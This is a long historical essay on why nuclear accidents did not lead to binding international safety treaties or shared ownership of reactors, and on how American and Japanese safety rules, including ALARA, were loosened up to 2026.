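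Anonymous diplomats gave differing accounts of who weakened the text. According to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Agency’s Board Adopts Safety Plan* (2011), one told the Associated Press that Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Argentina were the chief opponents of a stronger IAEA and that the United States was comfortable with the result. The diplomats in AFP's *Post-Fukushima UN 'action plan' approved* (2011) blamed American pressure above all. China and the United States appear in every account. The American ambassador, Glyn Davies, argued publicly that countries should first finish their national assessments and use existing programmes.

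Japan's recent experience gave some support to the American position. An IAEA team had reviewed and praised Japan's regulator in 2007, so it was reasonable to question whether more such visits would help. Amano's scheme would have addressed some of the reasons that review failed. Random selection would have stopped governments from deciding when to be reviewed, and other states could have read the findings. But the scheme would not have made reviewers more willing to criticise their hosts.

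Mark Hibbs, an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, told AFP that many points in the plan were sound but that states had not committed to carrying them out. Less than six months after the tsunami, a Western diplomat quoted in Eco-Business explained the weaker wording by saying, "As thoughts of Fukushima fade slightly, people are less willing".

### The Swiss amendment

Switzerland tried again in December 2013, when it proposed adding a paragraph to Article 18 of the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety, the article on design and construction. The IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015) reproduces the proposal. Operators would have had to design plants to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid releases "causing long-term off-site contamination". The same objectives would have applied to existing plants, to identify and carry out suitable improvements.

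At the regular review meeting in spring 2014, two thirds of the parties voting agreed to call a conference on the proposed amendment. A working group led by Argentina's ambassador, Rafael Grossi, met eight times to prepare for the conference and concluded that the amendment could not win consensus. At the one-day conference in Vienna on 9 February 2015, delegates unanimously adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety, which Grossi had proposed instead.

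If the parties to the treaty could not reach consensus, two thirds of all parties could adopt an amendment, which at that time meant 52 of 77. The EU had 28 members, which the German Environment Ministry describes as united, so they would have needed more than twenty other votes. Once adopted, an amendment takes effect only after three quarters of the parties ratify it, 58 in this case, and then only for those that did.

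Diplomats told Nasralla that the United States and Russia were the ones who opposed the amendment. They and their supporters gave several reasons:

- **Delay.** National parliaments would have taken years to ratify the change. Some governments might never have managed it, as Hans Wanner, the head of the Swiss nuclear regulator, acknowledged.
- **A split.** Some parties would have followed the new rule while others kept to the old one. Grossi warned of a "two tiered" system, and in Berdennikov (2015), in *Remarks by Ambassador-at-Large Grigory Berdennikov*, the head of the Russian delegation counted the treaty's intact "integrity" among the main results.
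- **Discouragement.** Stricter duties might have put off states that were already reluctant to submit to reviews.

Wanner also gave the cost of refitting old reactors as a reason. Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition* cites industry estimates that French utilities were spending about four times as much on safety upgrades as American ones, which may explain why a common standard worried the US government more than the French government. American utilities had also spent billions of dollars since the accident, and the NRC had just declined to require the kind of filter that the Swiss text might have called for.

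Blandford and May, writing before the Swiss proposal, offer a more principled argument against its wording. The NRC sets its safety goals in terms of deaths and illness. They argue that regulators who extend these goals to contamination should weigh it against other risks that ruin land, such as burst dams, chemical plants and oil spills. But the Fukushima accident emptied whole towns while its radiation killed almost nobody, so goals that count only health would miss most of the harm.

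Under the declaration, new plants should meet an objective much like the Swiss one. Operators of existing plants should assess them regularly and make "reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements in good time, wording close to that of the EU directive. The principles guide governments only "as appropriate" and create no legal duty. But governments agreed to cover them in their national reports, beginning with the 2017 review meeting, so a state that did nothing would at least face questions.

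The argument about delay is weaker than it looks, since the parties could have adopted the declaration at once and also sent the amendment for ratification. Wanner told the press that the aim of improving nuclear safety worldwide had not been achieved, but his own agency's announcement, ENSI's *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*, quotes him calling the outcome "a success for Switzerland". Japan supported adopting the declaration by consensus, according to *Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety was adopted at the Diplomatic Conference* (2015), from its Permanent Mission in Vienna.

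### Why 2011 produced no treaty

After Chernobyl, governments adopted two binding treaties within five months, and the first took effect a month later. After Fukushima, they adopted a voluntary plan within six months and a non-binding declaration in just under four years. The 1986 treaties dealt only with warning and assistance, so this comparison exaggerates how weak the later response was. The Swiss amendment is better compared with the safety convention, which governments adopted eight years after Chernobyl.

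One explanation for the difference is that the treaties governments needed already existed. Japan notified the IAEA within hours under arrangements that dated from 1986. The accident also brought an older compensation treaty into force, an effect that a count of new treaties would miss. Governments had adopted the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage in 1997, but for years too few countries with large nuclear industries had ratified it. Japan joined in January 2015, and the treaty took effect that April, two months after the Vienna conference.

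The existing treaties do not explain everything, however. Governments rejected duties to let foreign experts into their plants and to protect land from contamination, and no existing treaty imposed either duty. The difficulty of making treaties also does not explain what happened to Amano's reviews, which needed only consent.

The shrinking drafts support the other explanation, that states resisted more than in 1986. But we have little evidence that governments had become more protective of their reactors. In 1986 the drafters did not attempt rules on how to run a plant, and in the early 1990s countries with large nuclear programmes kept technical standards out of the convention. Resistance to such rules seems to have been much the same throughout. After Chernobyl there were still useful treaties to write that required little of governments, but by 2011 most of what remained would have required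 them to spend money or give up control.

Foreign governments also had less to complain about after Fukushima, because most of the radioactive material blew out over the Pacific. Chernobyl's fallout had landed on dozens of countries, giving their governments reason to make demands of Moscow.

Plant operators accepted more than their governments did. In October 2011 the members of WANO agreed to a review of every plant at least once every four years; the earlier aim had been every six. They also widened the reviews to cover emergency preparation and some design issues.

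## Why reactors were never placed under international ownership

Reactors stayed in national or private hands after each of the three accidents. In 1946, before any country had built a nuclear power station, the American government had proposed giving the most dangerous parts of the industry to an international body, but it did so out of concern about the atomic bomb.

### The plan of 1946

In January 1946 the US secretary of state set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, and David Lilienthal, a former head of a large public power company, to work out how the world might control atomic energy. Their consultants, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, finished the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) in March.

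The consultants first considered letting every country develop atomic energy but not make bombs, with inspectors to check. They concluded unanimously that inspection alone could not work. Peaceful and military programmes use mostly the same mines, factories and materials, so an inspector would have to judge what the owner intended. One large plant for enriching uranium (raising the share that splits easily) would need about 300 inspectors. Able scientists would not want the job, and inspectors who did no research would fail to recognise new methods.

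With international ownership, nobody would need to judge intentions. If only an Atomic Development Authority could lawfully mine uranium, any national mine would be a warning signal, whatever its owner planned to do with the ore. The consultants called an activity "dangerous" if it could supply a step towards a bomb, so the word had nothing to do with accidents. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, as people usually call the document, divided the field like this:

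| Activity | Who would own and run it |
|---|---|
| Mining and refining uranium and thorium | The Authority |
| Enriching uranium, and running reactors that make plutonium | The Authority |
| Research on atomic explosives | The Authority |
| Power reactors using "denatured" fuel | States or companies, with a licence, leased fuel and frequent visits from the Authority |
| Small research reactors | States or companies, with a licence and light inspection |

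Denatured fuel was meant to be uranium or plutonium altered so that it could not readily be used in a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) note in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that this is not technically possible, though people believed at the time that it was. The Authority's own plants would make the fuel and produce electricity as a by-product, so the consultants expected about half of all nuclear power to be an international monopoly.

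A reactor like the one at Three Mile Island would have been hard to classify, because most of its fuel is uranium-238, some of which turns into plutonium as the reactor runs. The Authority might well have claimed the reactor because of that plutonium, but the risk of a meltdown would not have affected the decision.

Bernard Baruch, a financier and President Truman's chosen delegate, presented a revised version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. In his speech, published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he asked for "managerial control or ownership" of every activity that might threaten world security. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, his version shifted mining and refining towards private industry. He also demanded swift punishment for violations, which the great powers could not veto. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate,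 Andrei Gromyko, proposed destroying all bombs first, within three months of a treaty taking effect. He wanted to keep the veto.

On 30 December the UN's atomic energy commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union did have a veto, and the plan lapsed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that scholars are reviving the plan's central idea for AI.

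Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", because there were several obstacles and removing any one of them would probably not have saved the plan. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway quotes Gromyko, who was later certain that Stalin would never have given up the bomb. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years and thought they needed the bomb to defend Europe.

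More sincere negotiators would still have faced two problems. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have exposed Soviet military secrets. The order of the steps also favoured the Americans, since a survey of Soviet uranium came early and American disarmament came late. Henry Wallace, Truman's own commerce secretary, complained that the plan required the Soviet Union to give up its only two bargaining advantages, the secrecy of its research and of its uranium, before bargaining began.

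### An agency that supplies very little

In December 1953 President Eisenhower made the smaller proposal that led to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Governments would hand some of their fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction, to an agency that would store it and share it out for peaceful use. The *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)* (1956) took effect in July 1957 and kept part of this plan. Under Article IX, members may supply material in whatever amounts "they deem advisable".

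Member states supplied little nuclear fuel through the International Atomic Energy Agency. The United States offered it 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, but governments that wanted reactors found it simpler to deal directly with Washington or Moscow. This also explains why the agency had so little power over safety. Article XII of its Statute lets it require safety measures only in projects or arrangements to which it is a party. If it had handled most of the world's fuel, it could have set binding conditions for most of the world's reactors.

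### Where states did share ownership

Euratom, the atomic energy community that six West European states founded in 1957, has only a limited form of the international ownership Baruch proposed. Article 86 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) makes "special fissile materials", chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, the property of the Community. Article 87 gives whoever lawfully holds them an unlimited right to use and consume them, subject to safeguards and health and safety duties. A utility buys its fuel, burns it and bears any loss in its value. When Germany closed its reactors after Fukushima, the Community's ownership of their fuel gave it no say in the decision.

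Euratom's founders were more concerned with industry and fuel supply than with accidents. CVCE's *Euratom's monopoly over the supply of fissile materials* describes a long quarrel between France and West Germany during the negotiations. France wanted common ownership above all to stop Germany from developing an independent atomic industry and to get cheap fuel for French plants. Germany wanted to promote its own companies. In February 1957 the six founding states compromised by limiting Community ownership to special fissile materials, which left out ordinary uranium. The fire at Windscale, in England, which led the British authorities to pour away milk from the surrounding farms, broke out that October, after governments had signed both the Euratom treaty and the IAEA's Statute.

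Joint enrichment companies came next. In 1970 Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed a treaty to develop gas centrifuges together, and the resulting company, Urenco, still enriches uranium in all three countries. In 1973 France set up Eurodif with partners from several other European countries, and Iran bought an indirect stake two years later. These governments wanted to share the high cost of the plants and to stop depending on American enrichment. Joint ownership also made West Germany's work on a sensitive technology easier for its neighbours to accept.

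Joint ownership did not always stop the technology from spreading. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer at a Dutch subcontractor of the jointly owned Urenco, took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan, which used them to make material for bombs.

The Krško plant in Slovenia is the clearest case of a power reactor with owners in two countries, though French and Belgian utilities had shared one at Chooz in the 1960s. Electricity companies from Slovenia and Croatia built Krško together when both republics belonged to Yugoslavia, and it began supplying power in 1981. Yugoslavia broke up ten years later, leaving the plant in Slovenia and the owner of half of it in Croatia. In 1998, during a dispute over costs, Slovenia cut off Croatia's share of the electricity. A treaty signed in 2001 confirmed that the two sides would share the power and the waste equally, and deliveries resumed in 2003.

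Slovenia and Croatia have jointly owned the Krško reactor for decades, but they do not share responsibility for its safety. The Slovenian regulator licenses and inspects the plant, and Croatia's half of the company gives the Croatian regulator no power over it.

The IAEA's fuel bank, at a metals plant in eastern Kazakhstan, comes closest to what Eisenhower had in mind. The IAEA owns up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium there, enough for the core of one large reactor, and can sell it to a member state that meets its safeguards conditions and cannot buy fuel on the market for political reasons. Donors gave about $150 million, a third of it from an American foundation backed by the investor Warren Buffett. The guaranteed supply is meant to give countries less reason to build enrichment plants, which could also make material for a bomb. Although the IAEA owns the uranium, Kazakhstan is responsible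 for storing it safely.

Concern about the spread of nuclear weapons also led to the fuel bank. In 2004 the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, appointed experts from 26 countries to study shared fuel facilities. The agency's description of their report, *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), gives "non-proliferation and security concerns" as the reason. *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (Glaser, 2009) likewise traces the debate to the fear that more countries would acquire fuel-cycle technologies. An earlier survey, *International Regulation of Nuclear Fuel Cycles* (1997), adds that the discovery of secret programmes in Iraq and North Korea had made many people doubt that inspection was enough. The IAEA's board approved the fuel bank in December 2010, three months before the tsunami at Fukushima.

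### Why the accidents did not revive the idea

None of these ventures followed from an accident, which supports the simplest explanation, that common ownership is a response to the fear of weapons. The consultants wanted it in 1946 because a peaceful reactor and a military one can look the same from outside. Meltdowns involve no such deception, since a reactor's owner wants to keep the core intact as much as anyone does, and a reactor under international ownership can melt down too.

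The explanation would be weaker if common ownership could have prevented the three accidents. It might have helped, since a single owner ought to pass on the kind of warning that never reached the operators at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. But the Soviet state owned every RBMK reactor and still failed to pass its warnings on.

The Authority proposed in 1946 would also have had a conflict of interest, because it would have promoted atomic energy, run its own plants, and licensed everyone else's. Article 8 of the safety convention was later meant to prevent this combination of roles. An international owner would have needed an independent regulator above it, and no such body existed.

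A second explanation is that each accident seemed to be somebody else's fault, but this was probably not the main obstacle. Foreign engineers could blame the American operators in 1979 and the Soviet design in 1986. They could not do so as easily after Fukushima, where reactors of American design failed in a rich democracy with a respected industry, yet interest in international ownership did not grow. Western governments had not treated a bad design as a reason for international control either. They thought the oldest reactors in eastern Europe were unsafe, and paid to close them without trying to take them over.

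Treaties and peer review also cost less than international ownership would have, and governments that had refused the random inspections Amano proposed in 2011 were very unlikely to hand their plants to the IAEA. This is good evidence that governments would have rejected international ownership if asked. But it is hard to find any government that seriously proposed it after an accident, so there may have been no such proposal for cheaper measures to displace. The international system Gorbachev proposed in 1986 was for sharing information and cooperating on safety.

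Changing ownership had also become much more expensive. In 1946 there were no power reactors to buy. By 2011 there were more than 400, and at even a billion dollars each they would have cost about a thousand times the IAEA's regular yearly budget. But the Baruch Plan had failed without this obstacle, so the cost of buying reactors cannot be the whole explanation. Governments also shut down reactors when they got enough in return, as Bulgaria, Slovakia and Lithuania did to join the European Union.

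Liability law gives foreign governments another reason to avoid shared ownership of reactors. The Paris and Vienna conventions direct all claims at the operator, so a government that became a joint operator would become liable for them too. But this can't be the only reason, because neither convention covered the Soviet Union in 1986 and nobody proposed to pool its reactors either.

States and companies have found ways to share the cost of an accident without sharing ownership of their reactors. Since 1975 American law has required every reactor owner to contribute if an accident at any plant exceeds the insurance cover. Japan set up a similar fund in 2011, after TEPCO faced claims it could not pay. In July 2012 the Japanese state also put a trillion yen into TEPCO and took a majority of its voting rights. The Fukushima accident therefore moved some reactors from private to national control.

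### What a worse accident might have done

Zaidi and Dafoe link the boldness of the 1946 plan to the circumstances of that year. People expected atomic bombs to destroy cities in the next war, a terrible war had just ended, governments were founding new international institutions, and the scientists who had built the bomb campaigned for control. The bombs had killed well over 100,000 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. No reactor accident has killed nearly as many. International agencies estimated in 2005 that Chernobyl might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed to its radiation. Other estimates are several times higher, but most of the deaths would come years after the accident and be impossible to tell from ordinary cancer deaths.

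So the three accidents do not show whether a reactor disaster on the scale of a war would have revived the idea of international ownership. The events of 1946 are also weak evidence, because they are a single case, the harm came from a weapon, and governments rejected the plan anyway.

The location of the damage also matters. Outside Ukraine, Chernobyl's effects were worst in Belarus, where it contaminated about a fifth of the land, but Belarus was then part of the Soviet Union. So none of the foreign governments that met in Vienna in 1986 had lost a region of its own to another country's reactor.

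## What the tightening cost, and how rules were loosened (1990s–2026)

The governments and companies that owned reactors paid for the new safety rules and mostly passed the cost on to electricity customers. In the United States, the price of a new reactor rose so much that utilities had stopped ordering them by the 1980s. Researchers still disagree about how much of that rise came from the rules.

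### What the rules added to the price of a reactor

The best-known estimate comes from Bernard Cohen, a physicist at the University of Pittsburgh who supported nuclear power. In *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990), he compared plants built by one Chicago utility. Its Dresden reactors, finished in 1970 and 1971, cost $146 per kilowatt, and the ones it finished between 1985 and 1987 cost $1,880. Consumer prices nearly tripled over that period, so the cost after inflation more than quadrupled. Cohen blamed what he called regulatory ratcheting. He reported that between the early and late 1970s, new requirements increased the steel in a plant of a given output by 41 percent, the concrete by 27 percent and the piping by 50 percent. Changes ordered during construction also made builders tear out finished work, which delayed completion while interest rates were high.

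Cohen's account gives little weight to other causes. In the same years, utilities were ordering reactors larger than any built before, often from companies with little experience of them.

*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016), by Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus, covers 349 reactors in seven countries. It uses the "overnight" cost, which leaves out interest, as if each plant were built in one night. The overnight cost of American reactors begun between 1967 and 1972 and finished before the Three Mile Island accident nearly tripled over those years, so the steepest rise came before the accident. French costs rose far more slowly, and South Korean costs fell.

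Jonathan Koomey, Nathan Hultman and Arnulf Grubler replied in 2017 that the paper's choices hid the true cost of nuclear power. Leaving out interest removes the cost of delay, one of the main ways changing rules cost money, and they thought the early demonstration reactors distorted the trend. The original authors answered that interest depends on how a project is financed, so including it would make countries harder to compare. Both points are reasonable. Overnight cost is the better measure of what a reactor takes to build, but it understates the effect of a regulator changing the requirements partway through construction.

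In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2020), Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues at MIT came closest to separating the causes of rising plant costs by examining what had changed in each cost component. More than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs such as engineering and supervising workers. They linked around 30 percent of the increase to safety requirements. On recent projects, workers had installed materials up to 13 times more slowly than the industry had estimated.

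If a reactor's real cost rose from 1 to 4 and safety rules caused 30 percent of the increase, the rules alone would have raised it to 1.9. That is nearly double, whereas on Cohen's reading the rules quadrupled the cost. The true share is probably somewhat higher than 30 percent, because some of the supervision and paperwork counted as soft costs existed to satisfy inspectors. But reactors have also been expensive under stable rules. The two that Georgia Power finished at its Vogtle plant in 2023 and 2024 cost about $35 billion, against an original estimate of $14 billion, mainly because the builders started with an unfinished design and inexperienced suppliers.

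### Deaths from the replacement fuel

Closing reactors also causes deaths from air pollution if coal and gas replace them. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha studied Germany's closures after Fukushima in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*. They used hourly records to estimate which power stations would have run if the reactors had stayed open, and how much extra pollution people breathed because they closed. Coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear power. Their 2019 draft estimated about 1,100 extra deaths a year. The version published in 2022 estimated the total cost to society at 3 to 8 billion euros a year, mostly from pollution deaths.

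In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi attributed other deaths in Japan to higher electricity prices. Imported fuel made electricity more expensive, so people heated their homes less and more of them died in cold weather. They estimated 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities, which hold a little over a quarter of the population. If the rest of the country fared similarly, the total would be about 4,500, more than the deaths attributed to the evacuation.

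The German estimate is based on the usual assumption in estimates of deaths from air pollution, that harm is proportional to exposure and no level is safe. Predictions of cancers from low doses of radiation are based on the same assumption. If those predictions are dismissed because there might be a safe threshold, the same doubt applies to the deaths from coal smoke, although the evidence for harm at everyday levels is much stronger for smoke.

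Safety rules did not cause all these deaths. Germany's reactors closed because parliament voted to close them, not because they failed a safety rule. In Japan the new standards did keep reactors shut, but American regulators let plants keep operating while imposing their post-Fukushima requirements. The deaths in Japan therefore came mostly from the decision to keep reactors off during the upgrades, rather than from the upgrades themselves.

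### What the money bought

American reactors became much more reliable after 1979. Emergency shutdowns kept falling, to below one per reactor a year by about 2000. The average plant produced 56 percent of its maximum output in 1980 and has produced around 90 percent since the early 2000s, so some of the spending on safety paid for itself.

The chance of core damage is harder to measure because the event is rare. Engineers estimate it by listing the ways a plant could fail and multiplying the probabilities of the steps in each. The average for American reactors appears to have fallen by a factor of four or five between the early 1990s and the mid-2000s, to roughly one in fifty thousand per reactor each year, according to figures from the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry body. Some of this fall came from better calculation rather than safer plants.

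World experience is less reassuring. By March 2011 the world's power reactors had run for about 14,400 reactor-years, and three accidents had melted cores, or about one accident per 4,800 reactor-years. About 6,200 reactor-years have passed since then without another. If the old rate had continued, the chance of such a quiet period would be

$$e^{-6200/4800} \approx 0.27,$$

so the clean record since Fukushima is only weak evidence that reactors are safer than before.

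The value of the American improvement depends heavily on which kind of accident it prevents. Cutting the chance of core damage from nine to two in 100,000 per reactor per year would avoid about one case every 140 years across a hundred reactors. If each case cost as much as the clean-up at Three Mile Island, about $1 billion, the benefit would be about $7 million a year. If each cost as much as Fukushima, which the Japanese government put at about $190 billion in 2016, the benefit would be about $1.3 billion a year. Rules that keep a containment intact can therefore be worth more than rules that slightly reduce the chance of a core melting.

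### Pressure from Congress in the 1990s

In the 1990s the NRC tightened its oversight and then loosened it, without a major accident. In 1996 an engineer at the Millstone plant in Connecticut told *Time* magazine that the NRC had tolerated years of rule-breaking there. The NRC kept Millstone's reactors shut for long periods and inspected other plants more strictly. Utilities complained, and in 1998 Senator Pete Domenici, who chaired the subcommittee that set the NRC's budget, told the agency's chairman that he was ready to cut that budget by about a third.

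The NRC soon dropped its periodic grades for each plant's management. The industry had long called these grades subjective. In 2000 the NRC introduced a system that relied more on numerical indicators reported by the companies. Inspectors now had to show that a fault mattered for safety before it counted against a plant.

Davis-Besse had good scores on all its indicators until workers found the hole in its reactor lid in March 2002. The previous autumn, NRC staff had suspected that reactors of this type had cracks and had drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse for inspection by the end of the year. The company asked for more time, and the NRC let it run until February. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the agency had acted largely to save the company money. Reliability figures kept improving in those years, so the looser system did not make the average plant visibly worse, but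 it was poor at finding an unusually bad one.

After Fukushima the NRC narrowed its new rule in 2019.

### Restarts and longer lives in Japan and Europe

After Fukushima, Japanese law limited reactors to 40 years of operation, with a single extension of up to 20. In 2023 parliament let operators exclude time a reactor had spent shut for safety reviews or court cases from this limit, so some can now run for more than 60 years after they first started. It also moved the limit from the nuclear safety law to an electricity law under the economy ministry, which had housed the failed regulator. Japan's new regulator, the NRA, accepted the change by four votes to one. The dissenting commissioner, Akira Ishiwatari, objected that no new safety finding justified it.

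But the NRA kept its power over individual plants. In 2021 it barred TEPCO, the owner of Fukushima Daiichi, from running the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant because of security failures, and lifted the ban only at the end of 2023. TEPCO restarted a reactor there in January 2026. In 2024 the NRA rejected a reactor at Tsuruga, its first rejection under the 2013 standards, because it could not rule out an active fault beneath the building.

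The phase-outs in Sweden, Italy and Germany can be traced to the three accidents. Sweden voted in 1980, after Three Mile Island, for a plan to close its reactors, and its parliament set a deadline of 2010. It closed two, lifted its ban on new reactors in 2010, and now wants to build more. Italian voters rejected nuclear power after Chernobyl and again after Fukushima, but the government has been preparing a law to bring it back. Germany completed its phase-out in April 2023, when it closed its last three reactors. Belgium passed a phase-out law in 2003, with no accident to prompt it, and repealed it in 2025.

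High gas prices after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine sped up several of these reversals. A country can cancel a phase-out without loosening its safety rules. Belgium, for example, still required expensive upgrades to the two reactors it kept.

### New instructions for the NRC

In the United States, Congress and the president have since changed the NRC's rules and mission. The ADVANCE Act, which passed the Senate by 88 votes to 2 in 2024, told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which set a goal of expanding American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050. According to the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*, the agency had to propose a complete revision of its regulations within nine months and finish it within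 eighteen, by 23 November 2026. In June 2025 Trump dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson, which weakened the agency's independence.

The agency had missed the deadline for much of this work, but it had finished several rules by November 2026:

- **New reactor designs.** The NRC published a separate licensing framework for advanced reactors in March 2026, more than a year before the date that Congress had set, as Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) reports.
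- **Aircraft.** A rule that makes designers of new reactors assess the impact of a large airliner will lapse on 8 April 2027 unless the NRC extends it, according to Nuclear News' *NRC moves forward with sunset of aircraft impact assessment rule* (2026).
- **Hearings.** For challenges to a licence that start from 3 December 2026, strict deadlines apply. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) notes that the NRC dropped its plan to restrict representation by people who are not lawyers.
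- **Outside advice.** In November the NRC narrowed the work of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which has reviewed reactors since the 1950s. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the committee will no longer review licence renewals as a matter of course. The change takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections.

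The NRC also let companies reuse data from reactors that the energy and defence departments had tested. According to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*, the NRC says it will still review every application independently. Those reviews depend on its staff, and the same article quotes Commissioner Bradley Crowell telling Congress that the agency had lost its "very senior, most experienced folks". The White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more posts. However, *House Passes Four Nuclear Bills, Advances Fuel Measures* (Keith, 2026) reports that the House voted in November to give the NRC more freedom over the pay of some staff.

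### Dropping ALARA

The most far-reaching proposal concerns radiation doses. American law limits a worker to 5 rem a year and a member of the public to 0.1 rem (100 millirem). Since the 1970s, ALARA has also required operators to reduce doses below those limits where reasonable. The requirement follows from the linear no-threshold model, in which cancer risk rises in proportion to dose. Under that model, even a small dose carries some risk and is worth avoiding when doing so costs little.

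Executive Order 14300 told the NRC to reconsider both the model and ALARA, and to consider fixed limits below which doses would count as safe. The NRC rejected much of this. Its proposed rule of July 2026 kept the model because the agency found no accepted alternative. The NRC also concluded that any safe threshold would probably be below 1 rem, well under the present limit for workers. But it proposed removing ALARA from its regulations.

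In place of ALARA, operators would follow what the NRC calls a graded approach. *NRC Proposes Overhaul of Radiation Protection Framework* (Kriha, Hill and Craddock, 2026) describes the steps for workers. Above 0.1 rem a year, an operator must train the worker, and above 0.5 rem it must measure that person's dose. Both duties already exist. Between these steps and the limit, an operator could compare the cost of further protection with $5,200 for each person-rem avoided (one person-rem is one rem received by one person). For example, a shield that spared ten workers 0.2 rem each per year would avoid 2 person-rem, worth $10,400 a year, so the operator could decline it if it cost $50,000 a year. At the usual estimate of about five cancer deaths for every 10,000 person-rem, $5,200 per person-rem works out to roughly $10 million per life saved. Cohen had estimated that reactor safety spending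 cost about $2.5 billion per life saved.

The NRC says that ALARA in practice became a demand to reduce doses "without a reasonable stopping point", which inspectors could enforce inconsistently. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said in a press release, "We're raising the standard for regulatory clarity, not lowering the standard for safety" (NRC, 2026). In 2021 the agency had rejected petitions against ALARA, saying that the rule asked only for reasonable effort. It still describes the rule that way but now thinks that practice has drifted from it. The industry caused part of the drift, since by the NRC's account many operators choose to spend far more per person-rem than the agency's own figure.

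The proposal would keep the limits only in part. A worker could receive up to 10 rem in one year, provided the five-year total stayed within 25 rem. Operators could ask for higher public limits case by case, without the present cap of 0.5 rem. They would have to report an unplanned worker dose above the yearly limit only if the five-year total passed 25 rem, so the NRC would learn of fewer mistakes. The proposal would also raise the threshold for radioactive releases into the air and water from 10 to 25 millirem a year. The NRC estimates that this would raise the chance of a fatal cancer, over 70 years of exposure, from 0.04% to 0.09%. For comparison, about 20% of Americans die of solid cancers.

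Specialists are divided, though few defend the current practice in full. A survey cited in E&E News' *NRC considers eliminating half century old radiation standard* (2026) found that only 3 percent of radiation protection professionals thought the linear model accurate and 73 percent thought the evidence at low doses inconclusive, but 61 percent wanted to keep the limit for workers. Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) quotes Amir Bahadori of Kansas State University, who agrees that people misread ALARA but faults the NRC for leaving out key studies that support the linear model. Nicole Martinez of Clemson University favours the graded approach, but thinks employers should measure individual doses from 0.1 rem and worries that they might reward workers for accepting more radiation. The Union of Concerned Scientists rejects the change. *NRC Affirms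 Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026) quotes one of its scientists, Chanese Forté, who accuses the NRC of following the White House and companies that stand to profit.

The NRC expects the industry to save only $9.53 million a year, and Bahadori thinks higher wages could cancel that out if workers came to see their jobs as riskier. The NRC has a stronger argument about unbuilt reactors. In Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC*, Nieh says that designers are "trying to hit a moving target" when they decide how much shielding will count as reasonable. A fixed figure would help them, but the NRC could have published one and kept ALARA. It considered a clarification but decided that it would not last.

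The proposal also raises the question of whether the United States would still comply with the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a 1994 treaty that requires its parties to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable. The NRC argues that its graded approach meets the definition in the IAEA's standards and therefore satisfies the treaty. Other governments can question this argument at a review meeting, but they cannot overrule it.

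The rule was still a proposal in autumn 2026. In March, officials said they were on track to meet the November deadline, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). By September, the planned date for the final rule had moved back to 17 February 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026). Until then, ALARA still binds commercial plants and hospitals. The Department of Energy dropped it for its own reactors in 2025 without asking for public comment.

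### Electricity for data centers

Demand for electricity explains much of the urgency. McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*, connects the plan to quadruple nuclear output with the growth of data centers and artificial intelligence. In its proposal, the NRC cites a declared national energy emergency and global competition in energy-intensive technologies such as AI as reasons to act urgently.

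Technology companies are also paying for reactors directly. In September 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of electricity from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which had closed in 2019 because it was losing money. Its owner, Constellation, is preparing to restart it under a new name. The AI boom doesn't explain the whole campaign to loosen the rules, since the petitions against ALARA date from 2015 and Congress ordered the new framework for advanced reactors in 2019. But technology companies' demand for electricity brought powerful new supporters to these older complaints and made delay look expensive.

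### Which layers wore away

The safeguards that weakened were mostly those that officials could change with a vote or a budget. Domenici needed only a credible threat to change how the NRC inspected plants. The independence of regulators, experienced staff, promises to close reactors and principles such as ALARA all depended on continuing political support, and most weakened as the memory of an accident faded or energy became expensive.

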